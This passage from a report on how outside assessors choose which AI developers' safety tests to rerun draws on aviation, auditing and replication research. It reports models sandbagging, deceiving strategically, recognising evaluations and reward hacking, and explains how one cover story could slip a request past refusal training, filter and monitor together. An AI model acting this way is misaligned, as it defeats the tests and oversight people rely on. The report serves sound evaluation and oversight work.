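The reviewers dispute the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

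The Knight Capital example is rather weak, since the loss is less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers use as one measure of severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that accidents are poor evidence about what a scheming model could do under human oversight. But the CrowdStrike outage suggests that one accepted change to important software can do enormous damage before anyone can stop it. If so, a model might need much less stealth than DeepMind assumes. Rerunning DeepMind's tests would not help settle this question.

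The reviewers also found no proof that Gemini wasn't sandbagging. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They judged the situational awareness tests similarly. A successful rerun would mainly strengthen the narrower claims about performance on DeepMind's tasks.

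Other gaps would have made it hard even to fill in the assessor's list. The safety case doesn't define "severe harm" or specify whether the assessed system includes tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or written it only as research.

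That last uncertainty is a reason to be a little careful with the reviewers' criticism. They applied the standards for a real deployment decision and set out to show that the system was unsafe, so a research paper was likely to fall short. Some of the missing analysis may also exist inside DeepMind. The reviewers praise the company for publishing the case and say its gaps reflect the state of the field. Balesni (2024) had already acknowledged in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers could not yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions such arguments require.

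The review took about four person-months, far longer than most assessors get before a release. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. An assessor with a week should probably do the same, asking for definitions and the relevant decision on the first day.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest precedent Barrett and colleagues know of. They cite their limited engagement with DeepMind as one difference. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessment work, although Anthropic and other developers have given it access and tokens. An assessor can review the arguments for many more claims than it has the resources to rerun tests for.

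### Which assumptions a rerun can test

A rerun can expose mistakes in how the developer carried out a test. It can also show whether a result holds for the released model, which matters because outside assessments often use earlier checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists assessments of a "near-final" checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and an "early" snapshot of Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied by then, but that result doesn't show how the released model behaved.

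For test A in the invented example, the assessor could first ask the developer to prove that the tested and released model files are identical, which would take much less work than a rerun. If the files differ, the assessor could run the test on both. A score of 42% on the tested checkpoint and 51% on the released one would suggest that the model had changed, whereas 51% on both would point to a problem with the original test.

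A strict rerun is much less useful for checking elicitation. If the developer's prompts drew out only part of what the model knows, the assessor will get 42% again by using the same prompts. To test the assumption, the assessor has to try to beat the developer's score with better prompts, more tools or more attempts. Likewise, the assessor would need new attackers using their own methods to find out whether test B's hired attackers were good enough. Repeating the original 59 attempts would only check that the old attacks still fail, which could be worthwhile if the developer had changed its safeguards since.

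The assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use is harder to test. Apollo found evidence that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strategically underperforming, and a higher rate of evaluation awareness in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had previously assessed. A model that recognises the original test will probably recognise the rerun too. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint will therefore not be enough to assess scheming, and that third parties should also examine intermediate checkpoints, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs during training. Apollo intends to offer such assessments, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument fits Steidley's point about shutdown tests.

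An assessor can also check whether the developer's test works. Redwood Research suggests deliberately planting misaligned behaviour in similar models and seeing whether the test catches it. According to Redwood, Anthropic relied on the assumption that its tests would catch such behaviour when it concluded that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood doesn't think current evidence strongly supports that kind of assumption. Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises in training, so catching it would be only moderately reassuring, while missing it would be more informative. If the test missed most of the planted cases, the assessor would have little reason to use one of its few reruns to confirm the developer's score.

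## Ranking tests by hazard severity, mitigation complexity and critical assumptions

The assessor must then decide which of the listed tests are most worth rerunning, based mainly on how severe the hazard is, how complicated the safeguards are, and whether the developer's conclusion depends on assumptions that a rerun could check. No published standard for advanced AI models seems to set weights for these considerations. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that no prescribed standards for third-party assessment existed, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still treated priorities as an open question in 2026. Assessors therefore rely heavily on judgement, though aviation regulators and psychologists have developed methods for similar problems.

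### Hazard severity

The main reason to rank tests by severity is that a mistake that could contribute to mass deaths matters more than one that could let through some extra spam. The UK government's AI Security Institute chose its subject areas this way. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes a general rule of concentrating on critical risks with the greatest potential for harm.

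Three or four grades of severity are probably enough, ranging from nuisance through serious but recoverable damage to large-scale loss of life. The grade should describe what could happen if the test's result were wrong, which may be much milder than the worst event in the same subject area. Suppose one of the invented developer's five biology tests only checks whether the model can recall textbook facts, and the developer already assumes that it can. An error in that test would do little harm, even though its subject is biological weapons.

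Ranking by severity alone can also exclude the tests most likely to contain errors. In the invented example, biology tests could take all four places. Test B, the attack on layered safeguards, would then go unchecked, although it has many more parts that could go wrong than a set of questions does. A developer may also take the most care over its most alarming tests, in which case the results for the most severe hazards would be the least error-prone.

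### Mitigation complexity

Complicated safeguards make it more likely that a reassuring result is wrong, or that it applies only to a set-up that customers never use. Suppose the invented developer had tested test B's three layers (the refusal training, the filter and the monitor) separately, and each had stopped 90% of harmful requests. If the layers failed independently, one request in 1,000 would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

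But layers often share weaknesses. An attacker who presents a break-in as routine network maintenance might get past the filter, the model and the monitor with the same story. In the worst case, every request that got past one layer would get past the other two, and one request in ten would succeed, a hundred times as many as if the layers failed independently. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases, so only a test of the combined system can distinguish them.

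Each layer also affects what the others receive. When the filter blocks a request, the model never has to refuse it, so a test with every layer switched on may barely test the refusal training. If the developer later loosens the filter because customers complain about false alarms, the model will start receiving requests it didn't face in the original test. A monitor tuned to an older checkpoint's replies might miss the same content when a newer checkpoint phrases it differently. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers examine whether layered defences prevent a single point of failure. It also concedes that documents describe the intended design and reveal little about how a system performs under stress, which is a good reason to rerun the combined test.

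To grade complexity, an assessor could ask how many layers must work together, whether any share a component (the filter and the monitor might be the same AI model with different instructions), what has changed since the test, and how much human judgement the scoring involved. The length of the documentation is a poor measure of complexity, because a simple keyword filter can have a sixty-page manual and a developer may describe three interacting layers in one paragraph. If anything, thorough documentation is a reason to lower a test's priority slightly, because reviewers can find more of the faults without rerunning the test.

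A complicated set-up is also hard for the assessor to copy exactly. If the copy gives a different result from the original test, the assessor may have trouble telling which of the two was flawed.

### Tests with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model with its safeguards on or off, and the two results measure different things. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses no requests. A post-mitigation model has refusal training, filters or similar measures, and is usually the version customers use.

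A pre-mitigation test estimates the harm someone with unrestricted access to the model could do. That covers people who trick the model into ignoring its refusal training, retrain it through the developer's customisation service, or steal its weights. The estimate may be too low because testers can't be sure they have drawn out everything the model can do. A post-mitigation test estimates the harm someone could do with safeguards in place. Bowen and colleagues treat this result as a lower bound because testers can't find every way around the safeguards.

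They describe four combinations of results, which suggest where a rerun would be most useful. They don't discuss reruns, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Dangerous capability before mitigation | Refusals after mitigation | Bowen and colleagues' reading | Most useful rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None found | Strong | Minimal risk, probably even if anyone can download the model | The capability test |
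| None found | Weak | Possibly safe to release, but more capable successors will need better safeguards | The capability test |
| Found | Strong | Possibly safe through a restricted interface, but unsafe to release for download | The safeguard test |
| Found | Weak | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve | Neither, unless the developer plans to release anyway |

By this reasoning, the most useful tests to rerun in the invented example would be test A or the virology test for the biological claim, and test B for the cyber claim.

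*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with four models. The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they measured chemical knowledge with questions too harmless to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. An assessor who reran only the knowledge test would have found the two models about equally worrying. These models are now very old, and the researchers present the exercise as a proof of concept, but the difference in compliance is large enough to illustrate the point.

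The assessor also has to check that a "pre-mitigation" model has no mitigations. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had reported cybersecurity tests on models "without guardrails", but those models still refused some requests. Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. In the invented test A, the model answered 126 of 300 questions correctly, or 42%. Suppose it had refused 60 of the questions and the grader had marked every refusal as wrong. If a version that never refused got half of those 60 right, the total would rise to 156, or 52%, which is over the 50% threshold. Asking the developer for the number of refusals would take a few minutes and might move test A much higher in the ranking.

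### Critical assumptions

A single rerun could overturn a safety conclusion if it checks an assumption that the whole conclusion depends on. The assessor can grade each assumption by comparing how far the result could plausibly shift if the assumption were false with how far it would have to shift to change the decision. Other evidence for the conclusion should lower the grade, because an error in one test matters less when an unrelated test supports the same conclusion.

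The grade should be higher if several tests share an assumption. If all five biology tests in the invented example used the same AI grader, and it marked unusually phrased correct answers as wrong, all five scores would be too low. Rerunning one test with careful human grading would also provide evidence about the other four.

An assumption can be critical even though the test has no bearing on it. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) defines a study as a replication of an earlier claim only if a consistent outcome would increase confidence in the claim and an inconsistent one would decrease it. An assessor can apply the same standard to each assumption by asking whether any result of the rerun would change its confidence in that assumption. The assumption that Google DeepMind's Gemini wasn't sandbagging would probably fail this standard, because a model that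 did badly on purpose the first time would be likely to do so again.

The assessor should record two grades for each test, one for how critical its assumption is and one for how much a rerun could reveal about that assumption. If the assumption is critical but a rerun would reveal little about it, the test is a poor candidate for a rerun, and the assessor should check the assumption in some other way.

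### Surprising results and results near a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's list, mentioned earlier, is a little different. It consists of results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Its example is a model that falls just below a danger threshold for autonomous AI research.

The two lists largely agree. "Critical to safety" covers severe hazards and many critical assumptions, and a score near a threshold makes more assumptions critical because a smaller error would change the decision. The Forum adds surprise to its criteria for replication and leaves out complexity, although it says in the same report that outside assessment is particularly valuable when developers introduce novel mitigations.

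The lists can still lead to different choices. Test B in the invented example is complex, but its result of 0 successes in 59 attempts is neither surprising nor close to any stated threshold. An assessor who looked only for odd or borderline numbers would skip it. A drop in the refusal rate for spam from 97% to 70% would be surprising but still not very important.

A developer's staff will probably recheck results that surprise them and accept the ones they expected, so the expected results in the finished report may contain more of the remaining errors. The assessor should therefore form its own expectations from the model's other scores and from earlier models, rather than rely on the developer's. If the invented developer's previous model had scored 45% on test A, and the new one was better at everything else, a score of 42% would be worth rechecking even though it seems reassuring.

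The AI Security Institute has piloted a tiered approach in which staff ran quick automated tests first and moved to slower, more manual ones if the results were concerning or surprising. The institute acknowledged that the quick tests might give false negatives. If a faulty test produces an unremarkable score, the score won't prompt the closer look that would reveal the fault.

The gap between a test's score and its threshold means little until the assessor compares it with how much error the test could plausibly contain. The invented virology test is four points below its threshold and test A is eight points below, so the virology test is the more urgent case if the assessor looks only at the gap. But if the developer tried hard to get the best performance on the virology questions and used a single basic prompt for test A, then test A could easily be the one with the wrong conclusion.

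### Estimating the value of a rerun

An assessor can combine these criteria in a simple formula:

*Expected value of a rerun = chance that the result is wrong × chance that the error changes the decision × harm from the wrong decision*

Mitigation complexity and surprise mainly affect the chance that the result is wrong. Critical assumptions and nearby thresholds affect the chance that an error changes the decision, and severity affects the harm. Because the formula multiplies these three quantities, rerunning a test for a severe hazard has no value if the result couldn't change the decision. Adding up points for each criterion could still rank that test highly.

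The invented test C would score zero on the assessor's original list because no decision depended on it. Suppose the developer now says it would add a spam filter before release if the model refused fewer than 90 of the 100 requests. The table below uses invented inputs for all three tests. Harm is on a scale where 100 stands for a biological attack or a serious network break-in, and effort is in days of work.

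| Invented test | Chance it is wrong | Chance the error changes the decision | Harm | Expected value | Cost | Value per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: dangerous bacteria | 0.10 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| B: layered safeguards | 0.20 | 0.4 | 100 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| C: spam | 0.30 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The tests rank B, A, C by expected value and C, B, A by expected value per day of work. The second ranking is usually the better guide when time is the main constraint. With five days, the assessor could rerun test A for a value of 5, or tests B and C together for a value of 9.5 and have half a day left over.

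Accounting for the time each test takes can also produce rankings that few people would accept. Suppose another hypothetical developer had eight small tests like C, and an assessor could rerun all eight in the four days that test B takes. Their combined value would be 12, against 8 for test B, so the formula would rank eight spam checks above one check of the safeguards against serious hacking.

### Reserving places for severe hazards

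An assessor who finds that conclusion absurd is probably objecting to the harm scale rather than the arithmetic. Test C ranks first per day of work only because the invented scale counts a biological attack or a serious break-in as ten times as bad as a spam campaign. If they were fifteen times as bad, test B would tie with test C, and at thirty times test A would too. Most people would probably rate a biological attack as much more than thirty times as bad, but nobody can say with confidence how much more.

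The assessor could reasonably reserve some places for tests on severe hazards and rank the remaining tests by value per unit of cost. This protects the most important checks from errors in the harm scale, and it prevents a developer from keeping a dangerous capability test off the list by making it expensive to rerun. The assessor should probably not reserve every place, because tests on severe hazards would then again crowd out tests that are more likely to contain errors. The formula is still useful for choosing among tests for the reserved places. Tests A and B both have a harm of 100, so the choice between them doesn't depend on the harm score given to spam.

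The ranking does depend on other guesses, though. If test A's chance of being wrong were above 0.16 instead of 0.10, its expected value would exceed test B's. An assessor probably couldn't tell those two probabilities apart by reading a developer's report. If outsiders had rerun hundreds of tests, the assessor could look up how often similar results had failed, but third parties rerun developers' safety tests so rarely that no such record exists.

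The formula also assumes that the rerun would find the error, which is often too optimistic. Suppose the 0.10 chance of a wrong result in the hypothetical test A comprises 0.03 from mistakes in carrying out the test and 0.07 from weak elicitation. A strict rerun would repeat the weak elicitation, so only the 0.03 should count. The expected value of rerunning test A would then fall from 5 to 1.5, the same as for test C, but test A would cost ten times as much to rerun.

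The direction of the error also matters. If a test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, the developer might add unnecessary safeguards, but this doesn't cause the harm in the formula. An assessor concerned mainly with catastrophe should count only errors that make the model look safer than it is.

Given these problems, it seems best to use the formula only for rough comparisons. The assessor can try a low and a high guess for each input. A test that ranks near the top throughout is a strong candidate for replication. If two tests keep swapping ranks, the assessor should treat them as tied and choose between them another way.

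### What aviation regulators check

Aviation regulators face a similar problem and have handled it more systematically. An aircraft manufacturer runs its own tests and analyses to show that a new design meets the safety requirements, and the regulator decides which of them to verify. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *Annex to ED Decision 2019/018/R* (2019) explains the process. The manufacturer divides its evidence into meaningful groups and describes how novel, complex and critical each group is. EASA then decides how closely to check each one.

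Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses a matching set of rules. Under the CAA's *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, the regulator considers how likely it is that a design fails a requirement without anyone noticing, and how much that failure could affect safety or the environment. The CAA's guidance on applying that rule, *AMC 21.B.100(a)*, gives fuller definitions of the four criteria:

- Novelty includes technology or methods that are new to the industry, the manufacturer or the regulator's own specialists. Replacing a physical test with a simulation can count. So can work that a company has done before if it has lost the relevant know-how since.
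- Complexity includes tests whose results need a lot of interpretation, and analyses that are sensitive to assumptions and could leave only a small margin of safety.
- Criticality is the potential impact of a missed failure. A group of evidence is critical if, for example, it concerns a part whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe.
- The manufacturer's record comes from audits, earlier projects and its work on the current one. The regulator treats an unknown record like a poor one.

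EASA (2024) combines all four in a matrix that gives each group of evidence a risk class from 1 to 4:

| Consequence of a missed failure | Novel or complex? | Strong record | Medium record | Weak or unknown record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not critical | Neither | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not critical | One of the two | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Not critical | Both | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Critical | Neither | 1 | 2 | 3 |
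| Critical | One of the two | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Critical | Both | 3 | 4 | 4 |

At class 1, EASA normally leaves verification to the manufacturer. At class 2, it reviews a small part of the evidence and attends few tests or none. At class 4, it reviews a great deal of the evidence, attends many tests and helps to interpret the results. EASA test pilots or engineers take part in flight-handling tests, and at class 2 they cover a small agreed set of test conditions, including the most demanding ones.

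Suppose an assessor used this matrix for the invented developer, whose record is unknown. Test B is critical and complex, so it would be in class 4 even if nothing about it were novel. Test A is critical but fairly routine, so it would be in class 3, and test C would be in class 2. This ranking matches the one by expected value, but the assessor didn't have to guess any probabilities.

If the developer had a strong record, however, test A would drop to class 1, alongside the spam test, and the assessor wouldn't check it at all. That seems hard to defend for a test on biological weapons. Aviation regulators have more reason to trust a company's good record, because it rests on years of audits and earlier projects. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) even lets companies with a satisfactory history certify some major design changes of limited novelty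 themselves. AI developers have no comparable history of independent reruns, so an assessor should probably treat nearly all of them as unknown for now.

EASA also decided against numerical weights. In *Criteria for the determination of the Agency's level of involvement in product*, which responds to comments on a draft, the agency says it wanted to keep the process as simple as possible, for example by not adding weighting factors for novelty or complexity. EASA has far more data than any AI assessor and still uses yes-or-no answers on novelty and complexity, so AI assessors probably don't need more precise scores.

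Several other features would transfer well. The manufacturer proposes what to check, but the regulator makes the final decision. The regulator always looks at some items whatever their class, such as the parts of a new flight manual that need its approval, much as an assessor could reserve places for severe hazards. Manufacturers must also report any unexpected event that affects the earlier assumptions, including a significantly smaller margin between passing and failing. An AI developer could likewise report when a late checkpoint scores closer to a threshold than the one on the assessor's list.

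EASA acknowledges that how a manufacturer groups its evidence can also affect the risk classes. An AI developer could similarly make a complicated safeguard look simple by listing each layer as a separate test. The assessor should group tests by the claim they support before grading them.

The biggest difference is that the aviation classes don't limit how much evidence can be checked. EASA can put twenty groups of evidence in class 4 and then find the staff to check them, whereas the assessor in the invented example can replicate only four tests, however many qualify. The matrix can sort tests into broad groups, but the assessor will often need another way to choose within a group. Aviation regulators also have the right to look at any of the manufacturer's evidence, whatever its class, while an AI assessor may have no access to the tests it ranked low.

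### How researchers choose studies to replicate

Isager and colleagues work on replication in psychology, where many published results haven't held up and researchers have far more studies to replicate than time or money to do it. Of the 85 published replications Isager reviewed, 68 gave a reason for choosing the original study. Of those 68, 52 mentioned the value of the topic, 51 mentioned uncertainty about the result, and 16 said the choice was at least partly due to the researchers' own interests. Only four mentioned low cost or feasibility.

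The decision model of Isager and colleagues combines value and uncertainty. Let *V* be the value of knowing whether a claim is true, and *U* the present uncertainty about it, from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). The claim is currently worth *V* × (1 − *U*), because people can make little use of a claim that they can't rely on. If a replication removed all the uncertainty, the claim would be worth *V*. The gain is the difference:

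*V* − *V* × (1 − *U*) = *V* × *U*

Isager and colleagues call this the replication value. It is a maximum, since no real study removes all uncertainty. They therefore claim only that it ranks studies roughly correctly, provided that how much uncertainty a replication removes is unrelated to the study's replication value. A study with a replication value of 10 isn't necessarily twice as worthwhile to replicate as one with a value of 5. The same caution applies to the expected values of the invented tests A, B and C.

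The two formulas are closely related. In one hypothetical example, Isager and colleagues calculate uncertainty, *U*, as 1 − 2 × |0.5 − *P*|, where *P* is the probability that a result will replicate. *U* is 0 when people are sure of the outcome and 1 when the chances are even. The invented test A has a 0.10 chance of being wrong, so *P* is 0.90 and *U* is 0.2. If *V* is the chance that an error changes the decision multiplied by the harm, then *V* is 50 for test A, and multiplying it by *U* gives a replication value of 10. The values for tests B and C are 16 and 3. Each figure is double the earlier one, so the order doesn't change.

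The formulas diverge once a result is more likely to be wrong than right. If test B had a 0.9 chance of being wrong, its value would rise to 36 under the simpler formula, but its replication value would fall to 8. Isager and colleagues' version makes more sense if the developer is open to persuasion. An assessor who is already 90% sure of an error should say so and ask the developer to withdraw the claim, which takes much less work than a rerun. But if the developer refuses to change its decision without proof, the rerun would still be worth a lot.

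Cost works in the model much as it does in the invented example. If a researcher can afford either one expensive replication or two cheaper ones that are each as valuable, the two cheaper ones are the better choice. Isager and colleagues also warn that replicating a badly designed study may not reduce uncertainty at all, however high its replication value. A safety test has the same problem when it depends on a critical assumption that the rerun can't check.

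They suggest using a formula to produce a manageable list of candidates and then examining each one, because some important reasons for doubt are hard to quantify. This procedure would suit assessors well. In the abstract for later work, *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, Isager, Van 't Veer and Lakens complain that few selection strategies have a clearly stated goal or an explanation of how their indicators relate to it. An AI assessor could avoid this by writing down its aim before it ranks anything. The formulas in this section are appropriate if the aim is to prevent a bad release decision, but not if it is to estimate what share of a developer's tests are accurate, which requires a random selection.

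The indicators used to choose studies for replication don't transfer so easily to safety tests. Citation counts are a common measure of a study's importance, though FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a guide for researchers planning replications, notes that other papers may cite a study as a bad example. Safety tests have no real equivalent to citation counts. The decision that depends on a test is a much better indicator of its importance than the space it gets in the developer's report, which mostly shows what the developer wanted readers to notice. Sample size is a more useful indicator for safety tests, because a test with 30 questions leaves more room for chance than one with 300.

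Isager and colleagues worry that people could manipulate a formula once money depends on it, for instance by promoting a study online to raise its apparent importance. A developer that wanted to avoid a rerun could instead make a safety test seem a lower priority, by describing a complicated safeguard as routine or using slightly weaker prompts so that a score came out further below its threshold. The assessor can make this harder by grading the tests from the underlying records instead of the developer's descriptions.

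## Fixing the final selection: how many tests, how deep a check, and a random draw

The assessor in the invented example has its twelve tests in a rough order of priority and sixteen working days, enough for four full reruns at about four days each. Instead of taking the top four, it should re-rank the remaining tests after each choice. The ranking scores each test separately, but the value of a rerun also depends on which other tests the assessor reruns. For example, if the five biology tests share a faulty AI grader, rerunning test A with careful human grading would expose the fault, and rerunning the virology test would then mostly expose the same fault again.

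The assessor should also leave some of its sixteen days unassigned, because finding out why a rerun disagrees with the original can take longer than the rerun did. Without spare time, it may have to report a discrepancy that it can't explain. The easiest way to free up time is to check some tests less thoroughly.

### Five depths of check

The table lists five ways to check a test, from cheapest to most expensive. The costs are invented figures for the virology test and assume that the developer has already provided access.

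| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can easily miss | Invented cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review the method | Unsuitable questions; weak elicitation; an unexplained threshold | Bugs; wrong grading | Half a day |
| Regrade stored transcripts | Wrong grading; shortcuts scored as successes; refusals scored as inability; garbled prompts | A mislabelled checkpoint; missing transcripts | 1 day |
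| Watch the developer run the test | Undocumented steps; settings that differ from the written protocol | Mistakes that occurred only in the original run | 1.5 days |
| Rerun some items | Faults in the harness; large errors in the score | Small errors in the score; faults confined to the other items | 2 days |
| Rerun everything | The same faults, with a better chance of finding small errors in the score | Weak elicitation and bad questions, which the rerun copies | 4 days |

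A method review can draw on much more than the published report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, written answers and interviews with key employees.

Regrading is often worth the effort because the assessor can check only the answers that could change the result. The invented model needed eight more correct answers to reach the 60% threshold on the virology test. An assessor who suspects that the score is too low can skip the 112 answers the grader accepted and check only the 88 it rejected. If eight of those are correct, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 97% of the time. The assessor would then regrade the other 58 if the sample contained a correct answer. Reading transcripts can also expose faults that a strict rerun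 would repeat, such as the reward hacking that inflated METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4.

The weakness of regrading is that the transcripts come from the developer. Financial auditors face the same problem with a company's own records. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Under its *AS 1105*, auditors who rely on information from the company should test whether that information is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. An AI assessor could check that the number of transcripts matches the number of questions and attempts, and compare the transcripts' dates and checkpoint labels with the computing logs.

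Watching the developer run the test is useful when hazardous material can't leave the building or the assessor lacks the equipment. But the PCAOB warns in its guidance that observation covers only one point in time, and that people may work differently when someone is watching. A developer's staff would probably take unusual care over the settings while being observed.

A partial rerun avoids that problem. The assessor could put a random 50 of the 200 virology questions to the model and compare each answer with the original transcript. If the developer's software had dropped the last line of every prompt, the assessor would probably notice within a few questions. A partial rerun would not settle whether the true score was 56% or 60%.

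Auditors also rank their methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* lists four ways to test a company's internal controls, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor independently repeats the procedure. A strict rerun is a form of re-performance. By this ranking, watching a test is weaker evidence than reading its records, although it costs more in the invented example. The ranking concerns routine controls such as approving payments, so it may not apply exactly to safety evaluations, but it is a reason to try regrading before asking to watch.

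### When many shallow checks beat a few full reruns

Suppose exactly one of the twelve results in the invented example is wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a full rerun always exposes the error and that regrading exposes it 40% of the time. The assessor could spend its sixteen days on four full reruns, or it could regrade all twelve tests in twelve days and fully rerun one in the remaining four.

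If the error is equally likely to be in any test, four full reruns have a 4/12, or 33%, chance of finding it. The mixed plan has a 1/12 + (11/12 × 0.4), or 45%, chance. Shallow checks do better here because a day of regrading adds more to the chance of finding the error than a day of rerunning does.

A good ranking can reverse this. If there is a two-thirds chance that the error is in one of the top four tests, rerunning those four finds it 67% of the time, while the mixed plan, with its full rerun on one of the four, finds it only 50% of the time. The two plans do equally well when the top four have about a 47% chance of containing the error. Rerunning the top four is therefore better only if the ranking is moderately better than chance at locating errors, which nobody has yet shown for rankings of AI safety tests.

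The type of error matters even more. If the assessor's main worry is that the developer tested the wrong checkpoint, regrading might have almost no chance of exposing the error, even if it covers all twelve tests. The PCAOB makes a similar point about audits, saying that auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. Reed and colleagues did a very shallow check when they compared three developers' reports. They covered many tests with little effort and found missing details, but they couldn't show whether any score was right.

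*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal auditors get the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities by checking the model itself, but that this takes the most resources and the results go out of date fastest. That is a reason to save full reruns for results that a current decision depends on.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

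In the well-documented case of gpt-oss, released in 2025, a method review took the place of a rerun. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, a process called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the "High" risk level, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

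OpenAI thought the experiments were too demanding for most outsiders to repeat. It also argued that independent attempts probably wouldn't have revealed much about the worst case, so assessors could do more good by examining its methods and evidence. This argument has some merit, because an outsider with a weaker training set-up would probably have produced a less dangerous model, and that model's failure to reach the High level would have been falsely reassuring.

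OpenAI names METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang as reviewers in its model card (technical report) for gpt-oss. They received an early draft of the paper and private details of the training data and methods, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. According to METR (2025), they also received test transcripts, but these came from a retrained version of a different model, o4-mini.

To be in scope, recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, improve elicitation or add tests, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. The reviewers submitted 22 and labelled 12 of them urgent. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. METR made 17 of its own, six of them urgent, and considers five of those six implemented and the other partly addressed. METR's table shows eight of its 17 recommendations implemented, but METR reads OpenAI's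 model card as claiming nine.

Some of the changes were substantial. METR had paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI corrected an early version that overestimated models' performance and reran all the models. It added training data on faulty procedures and a new test built from unpublished procedures, and it reported refusals separately from genuine failures.

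OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. It didn't select the best of several attempts on every test, because it expected little further gain from extending that technique. It kept ProtocolQA in its criteria despite a reviewer's objection that the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. It also left out a comparison involving refusals by closed models because it thought the result would be uninformative.

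The review probably improved the tests more than a strict rerun would have, since a rerun would have copied the original training data and the faulty ProtocolQA questions. But the review didn't confirm the final results. OpenAI took the recommendations into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss, so the reviewers had commented before seeing the runs that informed the release. METR later read the published paper but doesn't report checking transcripts from those runs.

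The reviewers couldn't fully check the conclusion either. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for the High level in biology and chemistry, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

In one outside test that went further, OpenAI gave SecureBio a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. SecureBio found that it generally did better than an ordinary version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 but remained below o3. SecureBio used partly different tasks, and its result supports OpenAI's comparison with o3. It doesn't show that the fine-tuning was as effective as an attacker's might be, because SecureBio tested the model that OpenAI had produced. Regrading a random sample of the final gpt-oss transcripts would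 have been easy to add, since it needs no training equipment.

### Why the selection should be hard to predict

A developer that can guess which tests an assessor will check has an incentive to take more care with those. In the invented example, it could polish tests A and B and give the less prominent ones to a junior team with little time. A dishonest developer could also hide an embarrassing result in a test it doesn't expect the assessor to check.

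Auditing shows how advance knowledge of a selection can be misused. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) announced charges by the US markets regulator against the accounting firm KPMG for altering past audit work after receiving stolen information about forthcoming PCAOB inspections (the penalty also covered cheating on training exams). Accounting Today quotes an SEC official as saying that the people involved stole the list of audits due for inspection in 2016 and improperly revised the working papers. An AI developer could predict which evaluations would be replicated without a stolen list if the assessor always chose the most severe hazards and the scores closest to a threshold.

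The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects by risk and the rest at random, and firms can't influence the choice, according to its *Basics of Inspections*. CFO, a business publication, reported earlier that there was no evidence firms could predict the selections, but that board member Jeanette Franzel thought some randomisation might still improve audit quality.

The timing of the draw matters as much as its randomness. If the assessor drew a test before the developer had finished, the developer could take special care over that one. A workable order for the invented example would be:

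1. The developer submits all twelve results, with the transcripts and a digital fingerprint of each model file and harness, so that later changes would show.
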